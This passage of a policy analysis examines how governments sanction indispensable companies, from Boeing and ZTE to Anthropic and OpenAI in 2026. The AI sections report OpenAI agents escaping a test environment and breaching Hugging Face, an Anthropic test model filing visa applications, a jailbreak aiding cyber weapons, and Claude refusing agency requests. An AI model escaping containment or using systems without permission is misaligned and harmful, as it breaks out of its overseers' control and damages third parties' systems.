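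Other governments rarely exclude companies for bribery either. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined 427 foreign-bribery cases and found that only two had led to debarment. That figure understates how often contractors are debarred, since some of the people and companies in those cases probably sold nothing to governments.

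Stevenson and Wagoner recommend that the US government buy from a wider range of contractors, which would let prosecutors threaten debarment more convincingly. They also expect the problem to shrink over time if the threat leads more companies to obey the law. But creating a second supplier of warships can take a decade, and the government would have to pay for spare capacity in the meantime.

### When a rival could take over

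The US Air Force already had a second launch supplier when it caught Boeing cheating. In 1998 it had divided a series of satellite launches between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, giving Boeing the larger share. Investigators later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents while the two companies were competing for the launches.

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units from new government contracts. It also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed. The rest of Boeing could still sell aircraft, helicopters and missiles to the armed forces, and even the suspended units received some launch work under waivers. The Air Force ended the suspension in March 2005, when Boeing accepted conditions on its ethics and compliance programme.

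The suspension severely affected the Boeing units involved but had limited effects on everyone else. The Air Force lost little because Lockheed's new rocket, the Atlas V, could carry the same satellites. Where the Air Force still wanted Boeing, it used waivers. D, as defined earlier, was small because customers could switch.

The Air Force lost that option in December 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed merged their government launch businesses into a joint company, United Launch Alliance. The Air Force had no other American company to launch its most important satellites until it approved SpaceX in 2015. If United Launch Alliance had stolen documents in 2010, the Air Force could hardly have responded by moving its launches to another company.

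The oil company BP had no such protection, despite its size. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended it in November 2012, after it agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the *Deepwater Horizon* spill. BP was a major fuel supplier to the armed forces, but they could buy from other companies, and BP's existing contracts continued. The British government supported BP's lawsuit against the suspension, as it had supported HSBC a few months before the suspension, but the agency still kept the suspension in place until March 2014.

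The cases of BP and Boeing's space units suggest that being hard to replace protects a contractor more than size does. They do not show that the government excludes every offender it could replace. They are also a small sample, which leaves out the companies officials quietly decided to spare.

### Limits on a product: the 737 MAX

Boeing's later trouble with the 737 MAX airliner lets us compare action against a product with action against a company. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and the other in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, about software that contributed to both crashes.

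| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | FAA grounds the 737 MAX | No American passenger flights for about twenty months |
| January 2021 | Deferred prosecution agreement | Boeing agrees to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million |
| January 2024 | FAA caps production | Limit of 38 aircraft a month, raised to 42 in October 2025 |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty | A judge rejects the agreement in December |
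| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge at prosecutors' request | No conviction; Boeing agrees to pay or invest over $1.1 billion |

Over almost seven years, the FAA restricted the Boeing 737 MAX twice, while the prosecution of Boeing never produced a conviction. Boeing estimated that the grounding cost it roughly $20 billion, about eighty times the criminal penalty.

Low collateral damage only partly explains why the FAA could act. Airlines cancelled flights, and Boeing stopped building the MAX for several months, which left its suppliers without orders. In January 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that Boeing's difficulties might reduce American economic growth by half a percentage point that year. The government still kept the aircraft grounded, because another crash could have killed hundreds of people. A restriction that removes an immediate danger has a high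 V even if it deters nobody. Punishing Boeing for its past lies could not prevent a crash as directly.

The FAA also had less to prove than prosecutors did. It had to decide whether the aircraft was safe, while they had to consider who had lied and what a jury would believe. Even so, the FAA was slow to act, grounding the MAX only after China, the European Union and others had done so.

The production cap began after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA refused to approve any increase in output until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control, but it let the company keep building and selling the aircraft. Airlines could keep flying the MAX jets they already owned once the jets had passed inspection, and Boeing's military factories were unaffected.

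Like the limit on Wells Fargo's growth, the cap would stay in force unless the regulator relaxed it. The cap did not restrict Boeing's output until 2025. For more than a year after it was imposed, Boeing built fewer than the permitted 38 planes a month, partly because of its own quality problems and a strike.

Both measures were aimed at safety, so neither depended on how dishonest Boeing had been. The FAA would have grounded an equally dangerous aircraft made by an honest company, and would have had no reason to ground a safe one just because its maker had lied to inspectors. Deterring the lie still depends on other penalties, such as fines, prosecution or exclusion, as it does with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

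The Pentagon had legal grounds to consider excluding Boeing throughout the case. The Federal Acquisition Regulation treats a filed criminal charge like an indictment, which is sufficient evidence for a suspension. It also counts a deferred prosecution as a conviction for the purpose of debarment. An official could therefore have opened proceedings in January 2021.

In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to a felony, which would have made it harder for agencies to keep contracting with the company. Under spending laws that Congress has renewed each year, an agency may not contract with a corporation convicted of a felony in the previous 24 months unless the agency has considered debarment and found it unnecessary. But the judge rejected the plea agreement, so the restriction never applied to Boeing.

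In March 2025, with the charge still pending, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, under a contract expected to be worth more than $20 billion. Lockheed had also competed for the contract, so the Air Force could have excluded Boeing from this purchase and still had a bidder. Officials may be unwilling to exclude a contractor even when a capable rival is available.

### Were the contractors spared because they reformed?

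*A House of Cards Falls* (2012), a reply to Stevenson and Wagoner from George Washington University's law faculty, offers a more favourable explanation for the lack of debarments. It objects that they treat debarment as a punishment for past misconduct, a use the regulation forbids. If a company has dismissed the people responsible, repaid the money and accepted a monitor, the government may have nothing left to protect itself from. Agencies would then lose a supplier without becoming any safer if the company were excluded.

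The interagency committee defends the system on the same grounds. It regards contractors that have taken enough corrective action as fit to do business with the government again, whatever they did before.

Large contractors would receive many administrative agreements whether officials were responding to the contractors' reforms or to the government's dependence on them. A company with 100,000 employees can quickly hire lawyers, investigators and compliance staff, and it may also be the only manufacturer of a particular submarine. A family business with twelve employees may be unable to afford an outside monitor, and the government can easily find another supplier. The counts of exclusions are therefore consistent with both explanations. The share prices that Karpoff and colleagues studied are too, since investors might have expected influential companies to reform faster.

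A better test would compare contractors that had committed similar offences and made similar reforms but faced different numbers of rivals. If officials excluded the easily replaced contractors more often, the government's dependence on the others would be the more likely reason for sparing them. Researchers could read the administrative agreements, which the government publishes, but they would also need records of the cases that officials closed without an agreement.

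A waiver is better evidence that the government needs a contractor than the end of a suspension is. Officials can end a suspension because they believe the contractor has reformed, whereas a waiver makes an exception for a company that has not yet regained the government's trust. The waivers for Boeing's space units are therefore evidence that the government still needed them, even though Lockheed could take over seven launches.

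The reform explanation also fits the 737 MAX case poorly. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. The regulation allows a separate judgment on each division, so a Pentagon official could reasonably have decided that failures in the airliner business were weak evidence about the people who build fighters. Without written reasons for leaving Boeing eligible, outsiders cannot tell whether officials reasoned this way or were reluctant to lose a supplier.

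## What happened when the US government acted against AI developers in 2026?

The US government took severe action against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March it excluded the company from Pentagon contracts, and in June it made the company withdraw its two most powerful models within hours. Neither action punished a proven violation of a safety law. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers. By late November OpenAI had faced investigations and lawsuits over the breach, but no authority had publicly ordered it to withdraw a model or stop selling to the government.

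### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with ClaudeGov, a version of its Claude model for government work. In early 2026, they disagreed about how the armed forces could use it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

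Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the armed forces needed a model that the first treated as too risky for them to use.

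In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally barred the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon later had until 30 September to end its dealings with Anthropic, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. These seven months gave the armed forces time to replace Claude, which reduced the damage to the state, but the delay also made the danger look less urgent than the government claimed.

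The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its AI to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

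If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI very similar to those it rejected from Anthropic. The contracts could still differ on who decides whether a use is allowed. A supplier that can refuse an operation has more control over the military than one that has to trust the Pentagon's judgment.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in different courts. In August a federal court in California rejected the exclusion based on a statute about sabotage by an "adversary" and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

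About a week later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). He could say this because the second exclusion was still in force. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it by two votes to one.

The statute behind the second exclusion covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the person did not need a malicious purpose. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice and would have ruled for Anthropic.

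The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the majority considered that reasonable. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov after delivery, but the majority accepted that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

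The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is unconvinced, pointing out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the Pentagon kept using ClaudeGov after declaring the company a risk. The majority answered that this continued use was limited. It also excused the Pentagon for not following the statute's normal procedure because of the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

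The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. On the California court's account, the government punished a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its public statements, which would mean the government dropped a supplier after a failed negotiation. The government was not enforcing a safety rule on either account.

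Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the "supply-chain risk" label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The ruling makes the label much easier to apply to American developers, all of which train their own models and can update them. Even a developer that obeys every safety rule can do this. If these abilities are enough to justify exclusion, the law does little to separate companies that deserve it from those that don't, and an official has to decide.

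On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

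### How much the exclusion hurt

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the exclusion as an active legal requirement. But the requirement is narrower than a blanket ban. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only after a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the duty concerns work done in performing the government contract. Whether it extends to general office work depends on the case. A defence manufacturer might therefore have to remove Claude from its missile software but be able to keep it for payroll.

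Anthropic's revenue grew quickly while the exclusion was in force, and its record stock-market flotation followed in November. Losing Pentagon business may have reduced its income and hurt its reputation, but it did not come close to ruining the company. The same order would have hurt a company that makes only missiles far more. Anthropic's loss (S in the terms used earlier) was therefore small for a sanction that sounds so severe.

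The exclusion shows that the Pentagon was willing to give up a model it valued, at least gradually, at the start of a war. Officials almost certainly knew that losing the model would hurt the military, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it only days before. They may have decided that relying on a supplier that could refuse them was more dangerous, or that OpenAI could replace most of what they were losing.

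### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to end all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

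The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Rozenshtein sets out the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a way to get around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone make a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

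Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and rents it computers. Amazon stood to lose money if the models went offline, so it had little reason to invent the jailbreak. But Amazon's report does not establish how much the jailbreak would help an attacker beyond what other models already offered.

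The department did not publish its legal basis. It probably relied on notices to single companies under the export-control law described earlier. Officials had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

He finds the legal argument plausible but uncertain, with its strength depending on what the department was trying to control. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are the easiest part to treat as a controlled technology. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

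The department could also argue that dangerous answers from the model, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled information. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend them to foreign remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

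Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was losing the use of its best products, and officials worried that a long ban would reduce confidence in the American AI industry. The department eased the restriction within weeks and then lifted it in return for promises from Anthropic. The original letter had set no public standard for lifting the restriction, so the company had to negotiate.

A short withdrawal is expensive but much less severe than losing a licence. The developer in the earlier example has revenue of $192 million a day. If the withdrawn models earned a third of that, three weeks without them would cost about $1.3 billion in revenue. Deterring the developer from skipping the safety measure would take a loss of $4 billion, so the withdrawal would need to last about nine weeks, even if it were certain to follow detection. The true loss could be larger if customers left for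 good, or smaller if they moved temporarily to the developer's older models.

### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman introduced the change publicly with the words "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

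No statute required OpenAI to ask for approval. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June said that it did not authorise a compulsory licensing system for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration created such a system in practice by punishing Anthropic and letting other developers draw their own conclusions. The administration completed a voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what a developer must do to obtain approval.

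OpenAI accepted a delay two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, which is the best evidence from 2026 that a severe sanction against one AI developer can influence another. If the sanction against Anthropic contributed to OpenAI's decision, its value to the government was larger than its effect on Anthropic alone. That would count against the worry, raised by the chain-store paradox, that punishing one company has little deterrent value in an industry with only a few members.

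OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It described the limited release as part of its continuing work with the government, and a delay of less than two weeks was a small sacrifice for good relations with a regulator and customer. A request to cancel a model worth billions would be a harder test. The request also wasn't based on a published safety rule, so OpenAI learned only to take an official's request seriously.

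### What OpenAI faced after the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They used stolen login details and a previously unknown software weakness, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that the models involved included GPT-5.6, which the administration had approved for broad release days before, and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

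The next month, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. In mid-October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for violating consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California filed its own suit on 16 November.

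At the federal level, OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency. According to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026), the FTC investigation also covers Anthropic and became public at the end of September. Two weeks later, the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

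| Authority | Response | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Demand for information in August | No sanction attached |
| US Senate | Inquiry | No power to impose a penalty |
| FTC | Investigation, with subpoenas in October | No penalty announced |
| Eight state attorneys general | Consumer-protection suit in October | No penalty announced |
| California attorney general | Subpoena in October, suit in November | No ruling |

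OpenAI also paused some of its own model training after the breach. No authority had ordered the pauses, and the company could decide when to end them. It may have acted out of sincere concern for safety, fear of what regulators might do, or both. But a voluntary pause is not evidence that the government would impose one.

California is seeking the most in its case. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He says the breach was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG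 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI secure its tests and monitor its agents, to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to fine the two OpenAI entities he is suing $2,500 each per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, which the developer in the earlier example earns in about three minutes. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the fine for one entity would reach $2.5 billion. How the court counts violations could therefore matter more than the amount set by the statute, as it did when prosecutors fined TD Bank's holding company for each day of its violation.

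An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company more than the fine. It could also reduce the chance of another breach without taking any model away from existing customers. The suit fits the earlier point that state attorneys general have less reason than federal officials to hold back. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported compulsory shutdown controls and annual audits, but Bonta still sued less than four weeks later.

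### Warnings from the White House

While the FTC and the states investigated, the White House relied mainly on agreements with the companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls and outside audits, an approach Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A few days later, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations.

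Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that an Anthropic test model prompted the task force's first action by submitting applications for US visas. A State Department official said that the department processed none of the 20 applications and that its systems remained secure. The task force declared that reporting and repairing such incidents was a national security duty. It did not specify a penalty for companies that failed to do so (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*).

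Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, spoke more sternly. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* quotes him telling developers whose products break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to make sure it didn't happen again. This response was mild, as one would expect for an incident involving unfinished forms on a public website.

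By November the task force had become more conciliatory. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that an official had told Bloomberg the task force had urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report more of them. Bloomberg described this as a move from threats to incentives. However, Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as being for companies whose defences AI attackers overwhelm.

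Geller's version would protect a victim such as Hugging Face, while Bloomberg's could also protect the developer whose agents attacked it. The passage Geller quotes refers to organisations whose protections were reasonable until recently, which sounds more like the victims than the developers. If agencies apply the relief to developers, companies will have less reason to hide incidents but also less reason to prevent them.

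### Why the responses differed so much

Anthropic lost two models within hours because of a jailbreak that might have helped attackers, while OpenAI faced months of questions after its agents carried out an actual attack. The most obvious explanation for the difference is that the administration disliked Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it justified his decision to expel the company from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

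Other differences could have mattered. Anthropic was still offering Fable to the public when the government acted, so an order could remove a danger immediately. OpenAI disclosed its breach after the attack had ended. Export controls on foreign customers would not have stopped agents from escaping an American test environment, although officials could have looked for another way to halt the tests.

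The companies also responded differently to the government. OpenAI published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and accepted the earlier limits on GPT-5.6. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract term and, by Sacks's account, refused to fix or withdraw Fable.

| Episode | What the company did | Severe federal sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, February and March | Anthropic refused a contract term | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts |
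| Fable jailbreak, June | Anthropic refused a request, according to Sacks | Withdrawal of two models |
| GPT-5.6 launch, June | OpenAI agreed to a limited release | None |
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI reported the breach and changed its safeguards | None by late November |
| Visa applications, October | Anthropic reported them and said they had stopped | None announced |

Whether a company refused predicts the outcome in all five rows, while being out of favour does not explain why Anthropic was treated mildly in October. But the visa incident was minor, and there are only two companies to compare. Favour could also affect which requests a company receives. Officials had no reason to ask OpenAI to give up contract limits that they were willing to accept. Separating the two explanations would take a case where a company on good terms with the administration refuses a serious request,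 or where Anthropic commits a serious violation and then cooperates fully.

### Would the government switch off a leading model again?

In June 2026, the US government gave up two of the most advanced models in the world by disabling them at short notice, even though the developer was American and Amazon had a large stake in it. This supports the view that severe sanctions are believable, because companies can no longer assume that their national importance makes such action impossible. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

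The reversal is harder to fit into that argument. To carry through a sanction, which happens with probability q, the government must keep it in force, and the damage from a shutdown grows with time. Customers can wait a weekend for a model to return, but after two months many will have rebuilt their systems around a rival. Suppose an order brings the government 10 units of benefit in total and half a unit of harm for each day that the models stay offline. After 20 days, the harm exceeds the benefit. If most of the benefit comes from the initial shock, the government will want to end the order even sooner, and a developer that knows this can wait or bargain.

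The order was also easier to impose than revoking a licence would be. It named two models, so Anthropic remained in business, and competitors could serve customers who needed a replacement immediately. The government could restore the models if it had made a mistake. The sanction was believable because these features reduced the damage to others, but a developer cannot infer from them whether the government would close the whole company.

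The June order was brief and negotiable, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was still in force in late November, more than eight months after Hegseth imposed it, and Anthropic's lawsuits had removed only half of it. The exclusion did less damage to the country than the June order because most of Anthropic's customers could keep using Claude. Regulators' long-lasting limits on Wells Fargo's growth and Boeing's production had the same advantage.

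### When companies learn to seek favour

Developers can learn more from both actions about the consequences of displeasing officials than about the consequences of breaking a rule. A sanction deters violations only if a company can reduce its risk by complying. The earlier condition, p × q × S > g, relies on the assumption that a company that complies will escape punishment, which fails when officials punish selectively.

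Suppose a developer that is out of favour believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing its licence if it violates a safety rule and a 9 percent chance if it complies, because officials can find another reason to act. If the licence is worth $100 billion, complying reduces the developer's expected loss by 1 percent of that, or $1 billion, so it will break the rule if doing so gains it $2 billion. A developer in favour might face a 1 percent chance if it violates the rule and none if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss by the same $1 billion, so it makes the same choice.

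When both companies comply, moving from disfavour into favour would reduce the first company's risk of ruin from 9 percent to zero, which is worth $9 billion. It should therefore care much more about its relations with officials than about the safety rule. It might hire people close to the president, praise his policies or accept contract terms that it thinks are dangerous. The government would look severe because it threatened one company with a substantial chance of ruin, but it would deter neither company from breaking the rule.

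The figures are invented. Seeking the administration's favour can sometimes make a model safer. OpenAI's limited launch gave officials time to examine GPT-5.6 before the public could use it, and reporting an incident promptly may also please the administration. But seeking favour stops encouraging safety when officials want something unrelated to it. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits that the company regarded as safeguards. Other developers watching that dispute would have learned that it can be as risky to insist on a precaution as to neglect one.

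## Do China and foreign regulators punish technology champions more readily?

China punished several of its largest technology companies quickly and severely between 2020 and 2022, then spent years trying to restore their confidence. A government that punishes another country's champion avoids most of the job losses, but the company's home government can retaliate or bargain for leniency. The United States faced such pressure when it punished the Chinese company ZTE, and the European Union faces it now when it fines American companies. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced a penalty against any developer under the AI Act.

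### Ant, Alibaba and DiDi

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. In autumn 2020 it was about to raise roughly $34 billion in an initial public offering in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest ever at the time. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a finance conference that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that the country's regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering.

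Officials said that new rules on online lending might leave Ant unfit to list. Their concern had some basis, because Ant earned fees for arranging loans to hundreds of millions of people, while banks supplied nearly all the money and so carried most of the risk. Still, the timing persuaded many observers that Ma's speech had provoked the decision.

Regulators then fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma co-founded and that owned a third of Ant, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, and within days China's internet regulator stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the regulator fined DiDi for mishandling personal data, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each.

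| Company | First action | Fine | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Share offering halted, November 2020 | 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million), July 2023 | From over $300 billion in 2020 to just under $80 billion in 2023 |
| Alibaba | Competition investigation, December 2020 | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), April 2021 | Shares down about 80 percent from October 2020 to October 2022 |
| DiDi | App removed from stores, July 2021 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), July 2022 | Shares down over 80 percent in the year after listing |

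The fines were the smaller part of the punishment. Alibaba's shares rose about 9 percent in New York on the first trading day after it learned of its fine, because investors had feared worse. Regulators did not cause all the losses. China's economy also slowed in those years, Alibaba lost customers to newer rivals, and the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges.

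The Chinese regulators chose measures that did little immediate harm to the public. Alipay kept processing payments, and people who already had DiDi's app could still order a car. Ant's shares had not begun trading, so the small investors who had applied for them got their money back. If the regulators had waited a month, the same decision would have caused those investors large losses. The American government can no longer act that early against Anthropic, which now has public shareholders.

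The damage appeared later, as investors became wary of Chinese start-ups, technology companies laid off staff, and youth unemployment reached a record 21.3 percent in June 2023. China's leaders had promised in December 2022 to support internet companies, and in January 2023 DiDi was allowed to register new users again after a year and a half. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met Ma and other technology executives in Beijing. By then Alibaba had become one of China's leading developers of AI models.

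Chinese executives therefore have good reason to believe that the state can cripple even the largest private company. They have less reason to connect a particular violation with a particular penalty, because Ant lost its planned stock market listing after a speech. They can also infer from the later easing that the leadership found the campaign damaging and may not want to repeat it while China is competing with the United States in AI. An AI developer in China might reasonably fear offending the Communist Party more than breaking a safety rule.

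These cases are also weak evidence of how the Chinese state treats companies it considers strategic. Ant, Alibaba and DiDi ran payment, shopping and ride-hailing services. In the same years, the government subsidised chipmakers and defended the telecoms company Huawei against foreign sanctions. A better comparison for the leading American developers would be a severely penalised Chinese company that supplied the army or made the country's most advanced chips.

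### The ban on ZTE

ZTE, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment partly owned by the Chinese state, employed about 75,000 people in 2018 and depended on American chips and software. In March 2017 it admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. The Commerce Department also imposed a denial order, a seven-year ban on American companies selling to ZTE, but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the terms.

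ZTE broke them within months. It told the department that it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the shipments, but it had dismissed four senior ones and paid full bonuses to the other 35. The department activated the ban in April 2018. On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

This penalty was almost enough to put ZTE out of business, and American officials could impose it because most of the harm would fall on China. By ZTE's own figures, its American suppliers would lose a little over $2 billion a year in sales. The threat was also easier to carry out because the department had already decided on the punishment and suspended it, so it needed only to find a breach.

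Four days after ZTE's announcement, President Trump wrote that he was working with Xi to get the company back in business and that China had lost too many jobs. He later said that Xi had asked him to look into the matter. The two governments were negotiating over trade, and Trump was preparing for a summit with North Korea, over which China had influence. If Trump had kept the ban, he would have lost Xi's goodwill in both the trade talks and the summit preparations.

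In June the department replaced the ban with a new settlement. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which the government could take after a further breach. It had to replace its whole board and accept ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by the department. The department also imposed a new ten-year ban but suspended it unless ZTE committed another breach. The Senate voted to restore the original ban as part of a defence bill, but negotiators removed the provision from the final version.

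The denial order was set to run for seven years but had lasted 89 days. ZTE's shares still fell by about 40 percent when they resumed trading in Hong Kong in June, and the settlement was one of the toughest the department had ever imposed. But the carry-through probability, q, depends on both imposing a sanction and keeping it in place. The United States imposed its most severe sanction on a foreign champion without much difficulty, then lifted it when the home government offered something in return.

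### Why the restrictions on Huawei lasted

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may sell only with a licence. Trump suggested he might include Huawei in a trade deal, and after meeting Xi that June he said American companies could keep selling it some products. But the restrictions stayed, and in 2020 the department extended them to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. The Biden administration kept the restrictions and tightened some of them.

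US officials had a stronger reason to keep restricting Huawei than ZTE. They feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on foreign telephone networks or disrupt them, and a fine would not remove that danger. ZTE's offence was in the past, so a fine and new managers could plausibly settle it. The Commerce Department also granted licences to sell Huawei some older products. American suppliers kept part of their business, and Huawei never had to stop operating. With only two companies to compare, it is hard to know which difference mattered most.

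China's retaliation over Huawei fell hardest on Canada, which had not imposed the restrictions. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of American prosecutors, who accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Days later, China detained two Canadians. It denied any connection, but released them in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release under an agreement with the prosecutors. A small country that helps to punish another country's champion may face harsher retaliation than the country that asked for help.

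### American threats over European fines

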